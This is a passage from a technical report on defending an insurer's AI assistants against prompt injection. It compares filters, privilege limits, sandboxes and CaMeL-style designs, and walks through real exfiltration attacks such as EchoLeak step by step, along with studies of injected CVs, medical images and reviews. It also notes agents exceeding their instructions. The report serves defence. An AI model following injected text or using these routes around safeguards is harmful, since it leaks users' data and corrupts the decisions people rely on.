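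The insurer can work out λ by comparing the £20,000 it would lose if all ten malicious emails succeeded, at £2,000 each, with the cost of wrongly blocking all 99,990 legitimate emails. If each wrongly blocked email costs more than roughly 60p in staff time and lost goodwill, λ is above 0.76 and the more lenient checker is the better choice, even though far more attackers get past it. This assumes that every customer's email looks suspicious. If fewer did, the break-even cost would be higher.

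On ordinary requests, each defence wrongly blocked fewer than one in 200, and the strict prompt was slightly better for users and much more secure. The result therefore depends on the test messages, so the insurer should use its own customers' emails. Pfister and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank types of defence, because they put more work into the strict prompt than into the checker.

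Counting only blocked messages understates the strict prompt's drawbacks, because the prompt also shortened answers and changed their content when the chatbot didn't refuse. Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of messages, independently of one another, a customer who sends ten has nearly a 10% chance of at least one block.

D-SEC also points to ways of gaining security with less loss of usefulness. Players got through fewer levels of the game when the chatbot's only task was to summarise text than when it answered questions on anything. Another option is to end a session after several flags. With a limit of three flags, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had escaped every individual check. This limit would be less effective for the insurer, because someone sending emails can easily start again from a new address.

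### Why two filters that miss 10% may not miss 1%

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that also misses 10% seems to reduce the misses to 1%. The correct calculation is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if they fail independently. If the second filter misses half the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses 5%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

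A second filter can add false alarms without catching more attacks. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless emails will together wrongly flag between 1% and 2% of them, depending on how often they flag the same ones. In the worst case, the insurer would get 2,000 false alarms a year and catch no more attacks than before.

Different filters are likely to miss the same attacks. Three of the four filters in Nasr and colleagues' study were small language models trained on similar mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. In the Gandalf game, the checker was weaker than expected, partly because it used the same model as the chatbot and tended to fail on the same attacks. Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

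An adaptive attacker searches for text that gets past every filter at once. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, and their attacks still worked.

Combining defences helped against Gandalf's players. Only 14.5% of attacks failed against all three main defences, so each defence caught some that others missed. The level that combined the three was the hardest, although everyone who reached it had already beaten them one at a time. These players were members of the public who could give up whenever they liked, and the insurer will face more people like them than research teams with large computing budgets.

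*Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends adding detection signals that work by different mechanisms, so that an attacker has to defeat them all at once. It suggests that lasting defences rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. For the insurer, two classifiers that read the email are more likely to fail together than one classifier and a rule that checks whether the sender is already on the claim file.

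The insurer can measure the overlap by sending the same attacks through both filters. If each filter misses 30 out of 300 attacks and both miss the same 18, the pair misses 6%. The insurer should then attack the pair as a single system, because attacks adapted to both filters will probably get through more often.

### What to put into production

A production system should use a model trained to rank instructions, and its owner should compare models on recent adaptive tests. A more capable model isn't always safer, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show. Model developers sometimes publish attack success rates over repeated attempts, which are more informative than a single rate.

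Marking untrusted content adds little protection, but it is worth doing because it has little downside. In the AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it left the number of completed tasks almost unchanged.

An input classifier belongs in most production systems that read text from strangers, provided the owner has measured its false alarms on real messages and decided what happens when it flags one. It will stop careless attacks and copies of known ones, which may be most of the attacks that arrive. Phrase lists are unsuitable as a security control because they are too easy to evade and too likely to block customers, but matches may be worth logging.

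Ordinary code should check for any forbidden output that has a definite form. The system should also check every tool call before running it. A second model can help judge whether a call fits the user's request, but an injection may fool that model too.

These layers can't guarantee that a particular action will never happen, because all of them, apart from a few narrow checks in code, depend on a model's judgement of text that an attacker can keep rewriting. If the customer-service assistant could change the bank account that receives a payout, one successful injection could cost the insurer the full payout. Before an action like that, the insurer needs a deterministic control or a person's approval that works even if every filter fails.

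## Production systems: limiting the damage when an injection works

If an injection gets past every filter and the insurer's customer-service assistant follows it, the damage depends on what the assistant's credentials permit, where it can send data and what the insurer's other systems will accept from it. Software outside the model can limit all three, and these limits hold however the attacker words the injection.

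### Four ways to cut an agent's rights

The loosest of these limits gives the agent the same rights as the person it is working for. The assistant's login has access to all 60,000 open claim files, but software can confirm which customer is writing and retrieve only that customer's files. This helps much less when the user has broad access. If a manager can read every claim, so can an assistant with the manager's rights, and an injection in any document the assistant opens could use that access.

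A stricter limit gives the agent only the rights it needs for the current task. To tell a customer when a repair will be finished, the assistant needs the repair schedule but not the medical reports in the same file. OpenAI suggests that software create a token for each task, recording who started the task and what the token permits. The model shouldn't choose the task freely after reading the email, because an injection could make it choose the one with the widest rights. The insurer could instead ask customers to pick a subject on a web form.

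A stricter option is to give the agent rights only for its current step. In OpenAI's scheme, software exchanges the task token for short-lived credentials that each work for one resource and one action. The assistant would get permission to read the repair schedule, and then permission to send one reply. By the time the assistant could act on an injection hidden in the schedule, its permission to read would have expired.

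The strictest form also removes rights once the agent has read untrusted content. For example, an employee's assistant can search claims and write to colleagues until it opens an attachment from a garage, after which it can only finish a draft for the employee. The software that gives the assistant the attachment can remove these rights at the same time, so it doesn't need to detect an injection. In customer service, though, nearly every conversation starts with a stranger's email, so the reduced rights have to be the assistant's normal ones.

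### Sandboxes, spending limits and automatic stops

An agent also needs a sandbox, because limits on tools and records don't cover what its programs do to the machine they run on or the network around it. An agent with a shell and unrestricted internet access can also write a program to get round the rules on its other tools. AWS runs each agent in a small virtual machine, which keeps one agent's data away from another's. OpenAI warns that the software connecting a model to its tools does not provide this isolation by default.

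A sandbox doesn't stop the agent from misusing what it is allowed to use. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that answers questions by querying a database and running Python code. Sandboxing the code doesn't make the assistant less useful, but data can still leak through the analysis and charts it produces. The insurer therefore also needs a list of approved destinations for outgoing data.

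For actions such as payments, OpenAI recommends enforcing each limit as close as possible to the effect. The payment system should enforce the payment limit, because every route to a payment ends there, including any that the designers overlooked. The limit must cover totals as well as single payments. If the insurer let the assistant make refunds of up to £500, an injection that triggered 200 refunds of £500 would cost £100,000. A daily limit of £5,000 would cap each day's loss, although an attacker who used it up would also block honest customers' refunds until the next day.

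Production systems can stop abnormal activity automatically. OWASP recommends caps on tool calls, outgoing requests and steps for each agent and each session, with tighter caps for agents that read untrusted content. When an agent reaches a cap, software should end the session, log it and alert someone. The software has to do this from outside the agent, by revoking credentials or isolating the session, because an injected agent may keep acting while people investigate.

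The insurer's assistant answers about 50 emails an hour. Suppose software pauses it after 100 replies containing claim data in one hour. The repeated attack described earlier, which obtained 1,000 files at a cost of £2 million, would get at most 100 files before the pause, costing £200,000. But an attacker who took five files an hour would never trigger the pause, and would have all 1,000 after 25 eight-hour days. The cap is useful mainly for slowing an attack, and the insurer still has to limit which files each sender can reach.

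### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. It let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reported no known attacks on customers, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

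*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past one safeguard after another. The email's instructions were worded as a normal business request to the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and internal files. It then followed the instructions by putting confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer.

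A filter was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise the format the attacker used. The employee's program automatically loaded the image, which sent out the image's address and the data it contained. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data to the attacker.

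The controls described above would have had very different effects:

| Control | Where it could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The user's own rights | Nowhere, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the files |
| Rights cut to the task | At retrieval, by limiting the theft to files relevant to the question |
| Rights for the current step | At retrieval, if the email made Copilot look for further files |
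| Rights reduced after untrusted content | At retrieval, by withholding internal files once the outside email was in the context |
| Sandbox | Nowhere, because the attack didn't need to run a program |
| Outbound restrictions | In the answer, by removing every link and image, or at loading, by approving only sites that can't forward data |
| Transaction limit | Nowhere, because the attack made no transaction |
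| Automatic stop | Probably nowhere, because a single image request looks normal |

Reddy and Gujral also think strict limits on outgoing requests would have prevented the theft. They add that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, though Copilot would then sometimes miss a relevant email. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and ran no tests, and Microsoft hasn't published the system's internal details, so these are reasoned judgements.

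*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in Copilot, from February 2024, in which an injected email made it put inbox data into a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, and six months later Aim Security had found a route that needed no click. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links, which closes the route whatever format an attacker uses.

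A company can't always impose these restrictions itself, because when an agent runs on a vendor's servers, only the vendor can block its outgoing requests. In 2025, a related attack called ShadowLeak stole data from Gmail through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The request carrying the data came from the research agent's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing in its own network logs.

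### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI now sells ChatGPT with two levels of restriction. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for organisations on enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses in June.

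The setting limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. Users can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves its network. An injection in a stored page can still reach the model and distort its answer, but it has far fewer ways to send data out.

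Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. Important work may depend on these exceptions, but an attacker could steal data through any exception that can send it outside the company. Administrators should therefore test the exceptions together.

For everyone else, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features and lets users decide whether to use them. The label explains the risk but doesn't reduce it. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which is surely right for someone asking about recipes. The insurer could do something similar by giving employees who handle medical reports a version of its assistant with no outside connections, while the marketing team keeps web access.

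### Six design patterns

Turning features off is a blunt method. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns that let an agent keep its tools but take away some of its freedom to decide how to use them:

| Pattern | Freedom the agent loses | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results, or handling a request nobody foresaw | Pick the wrong permitted action, if it is in the request |
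| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted content | Changing the plan | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Reading documents together | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual LLM: one model plans and never sees untrusted content, while another reads it but has no tools | Planning around what the content says | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
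| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Improvising outside the program | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation: software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Using the user's exact words in the answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The action-selector is the most restrictive. It would suit much of the insurer's customer service, where people mostly want a claim's status, a form or a new appointment. An email that fits none of the prepared actions would go to an employee.

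Map-reduce is one of two patterns Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply to CV screening, the example at the start of this report. If a separate model reads each CV, a candidate's injection can't lower anyone else's score, but it can still raise the candidate's own, which is what a dishonest candidate wants. The insurer's decision assistant has the same problem, because the harm comes from a false repair estimate, and the assistant's job is to extract that estimate.

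### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known code-then-execute design in 2025. They called it CaMeL, for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose an employee of the insurer asks an assistant to find the collection time in a garage's latest email and send it to the customer:

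1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools. Without seeing the garage's email, it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, gets the collection time from it and sends that to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a value that the privileged model can't read.
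3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the collection time.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may read it. These records are the capabilities in CaMeL's name.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values it will receive and their records. It then allows or blocks the call.

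If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole claim file, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the worst it can do is return a wrong collection time. The program has no step that forwards a file, and the email can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by trusted information.

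The permissions in steps 4 and 5 are needed because a correct plan can still use bad data. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to it. If an attacker's text in the channel supplies a different address, the program still runs as written but sends the message to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by rejecting any recipient that came from an untrusted source. But someone has to write that policy, and it also blocks the message when the address in the channel is genuine.

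### What CaMeL doesn't guarantee

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values its quarantined model reports are true, so a customer may still get the wrong collection time. False values can also decide which part of the program runs. If the program approves repairs under £1,000 and sends the rest to a claims handler, a garage's injection can get a more expensive repair approved by making the quarantined model report £900. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, because the plan already included both outcomes.

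Longer programs give an attacker more branches to steer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screens and menus. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, 24 of which depended on a model's answer. Plans for the simpler AgentDojo tasks averaged five tool calls and four branches, two of which depended on a model's answer.

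CaMeL also treats the request as trusted. This is reasonable when an employee makes the request, but the customer-service assistant gets its requests from strangers. If the privileged model planned from a customer's email, an injection in that email could control the plan. For customer emails, the insurer should prepare the programs in advance and treat everything the customer writes as data.

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others. A user asked it to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents safely handled an injection in the database as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its written instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted. The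 messaging agent's new plan also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any system of two or more agents with an untrusted source, if agents can pass on what their tools return, outside data can change the plan for at least one request. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions between agents through one channel and anything that came from a tool through another, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. The interpreter enforces the separation.

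CaMeL checks a tool call against its policy only when the program reaches that call, so a long task may run for an hour before its last step turns out to be forbidden. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an action. When a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how, so that the model can rewrite the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

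### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that needed several agents. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Tasks are harder under these defences partly because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to document the format of every tool's output first, and a company would need to do the same.

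The researchers tested 949 attacked cases per model on a separate set of tasks. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and none with multi-CaMeL. These results are weaker than they look because the attacks were fixed in advance and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection. The researchers also set no policies, so the tests covered only the protection of the plan. The argument from CaMeL's structure is better evidence for that protection than the zero success rate.

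Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and three newer or less strict designs against an attacker that revised its injections over six rounds. The attack success rates are shares of attacked cases:

| Defence | What it restricts | Fall in tasks completed without an attack | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 52.4% on GPT-4o-mini |
| Progent | Tool calls, using a policy based on the user's request | Up to 7 points | 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini |
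| DRIFT | Tool calls, using a plan based on the request, with a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini |
| ROPE | Sensitive values, which must come from the user | Up to 7 points | At most 11% for any type of task |
| CaMeL | The plan, and the flow of data | The largest fall on four of five models | Not given as a figure, but the most effective overall |

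ROPE, a 2026 design, looks like a good trade-off here, but four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also worked on the ROPE paper. Six rounds is also far fewer than the hundreds of tries in Nasr and colleagues' study. The success rate of attacks against DRIFT more than doubled once the attacks could adapt, and Ma and colleagues link this to DRIFT's reliance on a model's judgement.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that run shell commands. Neither a control modelled on CaMeL nor an adaptation of Progent reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain. The Progent adaptation also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations, which left out most of CaMeL. Still, a shell is one tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about when an agent may use it is much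 harder to write than a rule about sending email. Results from AgentDojo may therefore not carry over to a coding agent.

### Which controls belong in which system

Some of these controls are cheap enough for every production system. Others take more work or remove more freedom, and are worth it only where the system handles sensitive data or can take consequential actions:

| Every production system | Added for sensitive data or consequential actions |
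|---|---|
| No more rights than the user has, and only the tools the application needs | Rights for each task and step, reduced after untrusted content |
| Credentials of its own, kept out of the model's context | Credentials that expire within minutes |
| A sandbox for any code it runs | A separate environment for each user or session |
| A list of approved destinations, and no automatic loading of outside images | No live outside connections while sensitive data is in the context |
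| Fixed rules on tool calls and their values | Limits that the payment or records system enforces, and checks on where each value came from |
| Caps on activity, and a way to stop the agent from outside | Lower caps, and automatic revocation of credentials |

The customer-service assistant needs most of the measures in the right-hand column, because it can disclose medical details. An assistant that answers questions from the insurer's public website needs almost none of them.

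For the decision assistant, which can only advise, these controls protect the claim files but do little to protect the recommendation. CaMeL could stop a claimant's document from changing which evidence the assistant consults, but not from giving a false figure for the repair bill.

### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

The usual objection to these controls is that they take away an agent's ability to work out what to do, which is the reason people want agents. AWS replies that enforced limits make it possible to use agents responsibly. But AWS sells such limits, and it doesn't say in its reply how useful the agents remain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede more to the objection, doubting that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents for narrower jobs.

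How much usefulness an agent loses to these restrictions depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write, so fixing the plan in advance does little harm. The loss is greatest when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, and these requests are also the most dangerous. In Ma and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, and in at most 63.9% when the user had named the action. Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading when the instructions come from outside content, which blocks the attacker but presumably also much of the user's work.

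OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, none of the insurer's limits apply when an employee pastes a claim file into a personal chatbot account. OpenAI advises telling operators which limit blocked a task and what would justify an exception, and asking for approval when a legitimate task needs more access than it started with.

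Suppose a CaMeL-style design made the insurer's assistant fail on an extra 13.4% of customer emails, as it did for the strongest models on professional tasks. Employees would have to answer 13,400 more emails a year. At five minutes each and £25 an hour, that would cost about £28,000, while the expected loss from injections in customer service is £1,000. Simple limits on files, recipients and hourly activity are therefore the better choice for most customer emails.

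The result changes if the assistant can also alter the bank account that receives a payout. Suppose 1,000 emails a year ask for this, ten of them are malicious, 5% of those succeed and each success costs £40,000. The expected loss is then £20,000 a year. Using the strict design only for these emails would add about 134 failures, costing the insurer £280 in staff time. The design would still need a policy that accepts a new account number only from a source the insurer trusts, such as the customer's own login, because the number in an email may be the attacker's.

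## High-stakes decisions that a person reviews

Limits on payments and recipients do little to protect the insurer's decision assistant, which only gives advice. If an injection changes its recommendation, the insurer relies on the claims handler to notice. How often handlers notice depends largely on what they read before deciding.

### Approving an action and deciding on advice

People review a model's work in two ways. In an approval, an agent proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it, as in AWS's Scope 2. For example, an agent proposes changing the bank account that receives a payout, and software holds the change until an employee approves it. In decision support, the model supplies a summary, a score or a recommendation, and the person makes the decision. The claims handler and a recruiter using the CV screener both work this way.

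An employee who is asked to approve a change of account number has a specific detail to check, the new number. Software can copy it directly from the pending change, so the employee doesn't depend on the agent's description. The employee can then phone the customer and ask whether the number is right. If the customer never asked for a change, the employee knows that the request came from an attack.

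Decision support is harder to protect because a successful injection may cause no suspicious action. Suppose a garage's repair estimate contains an injection, and an engineer writes in the same claim file that he doubts the accident caused the damage. The assistant writes a fluent summary that leaves out the engineer's doubts and recommends payment. It hasn't used a forbidden tool or sent data anywhere. The log shows a claim file as input and a recommendation as output, as it does for every other claim. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of CV screening, separates these attacks, which target the evaluation itself, from attacks on agents or code execution.

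The handler also has no quick way to check the answer. A phone call can confirm an account number, but the handler can confirm that a claim is valid only by examining the evidence, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

An approval step can turn into decision support without anyone noticing. An employee who approves a payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing is relying on the model's advice, even if the screen shows the correct amount and recipient.

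### Injected CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how far one sentence added to a CV can move a candidate in a model's ranking. They asked a model to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, with and without the sentence in one CV. One version of the sentence only praised the candidate, and the other told the model how to rank them. The researchers ran each test 100 times on two models.

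In the first pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. With DeepSeek-V3.2, either the sentence of praise or the instruction moved the CV up about four places on average. Since a CV in a pool of equals starts around the middle, that usually put it first or second. With GPT-4o-mini, praise hardly changed the CV's rank, but the instruction moved it up 2.4 places.

In the second pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the attack on average, and that weaker candidates occasionally overtake stronger ones. Their results for DeepSeek look worse than that, because the instruction moved the weaker candidates up 6.5 places on average. Five candidates in a pool of ten start no lower than eighth on average, so the weaker candidates must have finished between first and second on average,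 ahead of almost everyone with twice their experience. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gain was 2.6 places.

The benefit shrank as more candidates used the same trick. In the pool of equals, it almost disappeared on DeepSeek once about 80% of the CVs contained an injection.

Prompt injection is still rare in real applicants' CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ for text that a program can extract but a human reader can't see. They flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. In the data that went back furthest, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.7% by late 2025.

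More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden lists of skills or extra experience rather than instructions to the model. Some candidates were already hiding such text to do better in keyword searches before employers adopted language models. The study counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many of these candidates gained a better ranking.

General-purpose detectors did badly on these CVs. In a test set with 100 manipulated CVs among 10,000, PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging nearly every CV. A hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills, so a detector that sees only the text has little evidence of manipulation.

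Comparing the visible page with the extracted text worked better. Zhang and colleagues built a fast version that uses fixed rules to find invisible text and then asks a model whether that text looks deliberate. It costs about a hundredth of a US cent per CV, and they estimate that 86% of its flags are correct. A slower version, in which a model compares an image of each page with the text, raises this to 93% at 134 times the cost. The 100 manipulated CVs in the test set came from those that both versions had already flagged, so the test can't measure how many such CVs the new detectors miss. In a separate check of 100 CVs that both versions had passed, the researchers found no hidden text.

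The insurer could run the same comparison on repair estimates and medical reports. It would detect hidden text, but not visible false statements.

### Injected medical material

Medical experiments show that an injection can change a model's findings as well as its conclusion. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue samples. They made 594 attacks on four models released in 2024, trying to make each model report that the organ looked healthy:

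| Model | Cancers missed without an injection | Cancers missed with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the injected text was hard for a person to see. The researchers also told a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this didn't solve the problem for three of the four models.

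Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short surgical clips and eight tasks, such as finding a polyp or a forgotten sponge. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80% of the questions correctly without an attack, 45% with an injection in the text of the prompt, and 50% with false text on the screen throughout the clip.

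For ten clips that showed bleeding, the researchers asked each model to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Without an injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right. With one, it judged the four features correctly in 73% to 90% of cases and gave the right verdict in 77%. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did much worse, judging the flow correctly in only 37% of cases. The models made errors in their descriptions before they reached a verdict, so a surgeon who checks a wrong verdict against the model's description may find that the two agree.

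Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied advice given directly to patients. They simulated 216 conversations with three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to get three leading models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four.

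Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter the patient's messages on the way to the model, whereas a dishonest claimant can only submit documents. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones in these three studies, so the rates are poor estimates of today's risk. They are better evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't protect it from an injection.

### Hidden prompts in scientific manuscripts

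Researchers have used prompt injection to try to influence peer review. Some reviewers have a language model write their reviews, although most journals and conferences forbid careless use of this kind. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that in June 2025 people discovered manuscripts on a public preprint server with hidden text addressed to such models. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 of them. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two both requests. The other three contained longer instructions on what to praise.

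It is less clear whether these prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* describes a simple test of one. The model still included criticism, although the prompt told it not to. It rated the paper very highly, but it was also very positive about the same paper without the prompt. Keuper ran a much larger experiment in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) and reports a high risk of manipulation. According to *ChatGPT* (2025), a later paper on AI-written reviews, he had several models review clean and altered versions of 1,000 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference.

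Both experiments compared an altered document with a clean copy, and the insurer's testers should do the same. Without the clean copy, if the assistant recommends paying nearly every claim, the injections would appear to have worked even if they had no effect.

An editor who receives one of these reviews sees a scientist's name on it and may assume that a person has assessed the paper, even if the scientist only pasted in the model's output.

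### How people respond to wrong advice

None of these injection experiments tested whether a person would have caught the manipulated output. Research on automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's advice) does test people, but the experimenters supply the wrong advice themselves, without injection. The results are still relevant, because a handler faces much the same task whatever made the recommendation wrong. They may overestimate how often people would catch an injected error, since an attacker can choose one that looks plausible.

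*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the *Augmentation or erosion?* authors' clearest experimental estimate of the effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

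| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't apply directly to practice, because the study didn't use a real product and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

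Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

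Removing the AI would also have a downside. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone, which may explain the mixed results. On that view, a link to the page where the engineer doubts the damage would help a claims handler more than a paragraph of reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it.

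According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An employer controls at least the interface and the accountability.

### How people respond to approval requests

The best data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

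Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue matters, but more than four in five testers approved the command even early on, so asking for approval less often wouldn't be enough.

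Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. A professional who is responsible for the result might do better.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the protection off. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing rule that let it run almost any command without asking. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. People may examine a whole plan more closely than one command in a long series, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

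All of this concerns human review in general. The dangerous commands didn't come from injections, although an injected agent could propose similar ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves instead of relying on the automated check. It found that the check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

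### Ten manipulated claims

Suppose ten manipulated claims reach the insurer's handler, each with a recommendation to pay £40,000 that the insurer doesn't owe. A handler who reads the original documents catches half of them. A handler who reads only the summary catches one in ten, perhaps because the amount looks odd. The number missed is

missed = claims read in full × 50% + claims read only in summary × 90%

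The result depends on how many originals the handler opens, and on how the handler chooses them:

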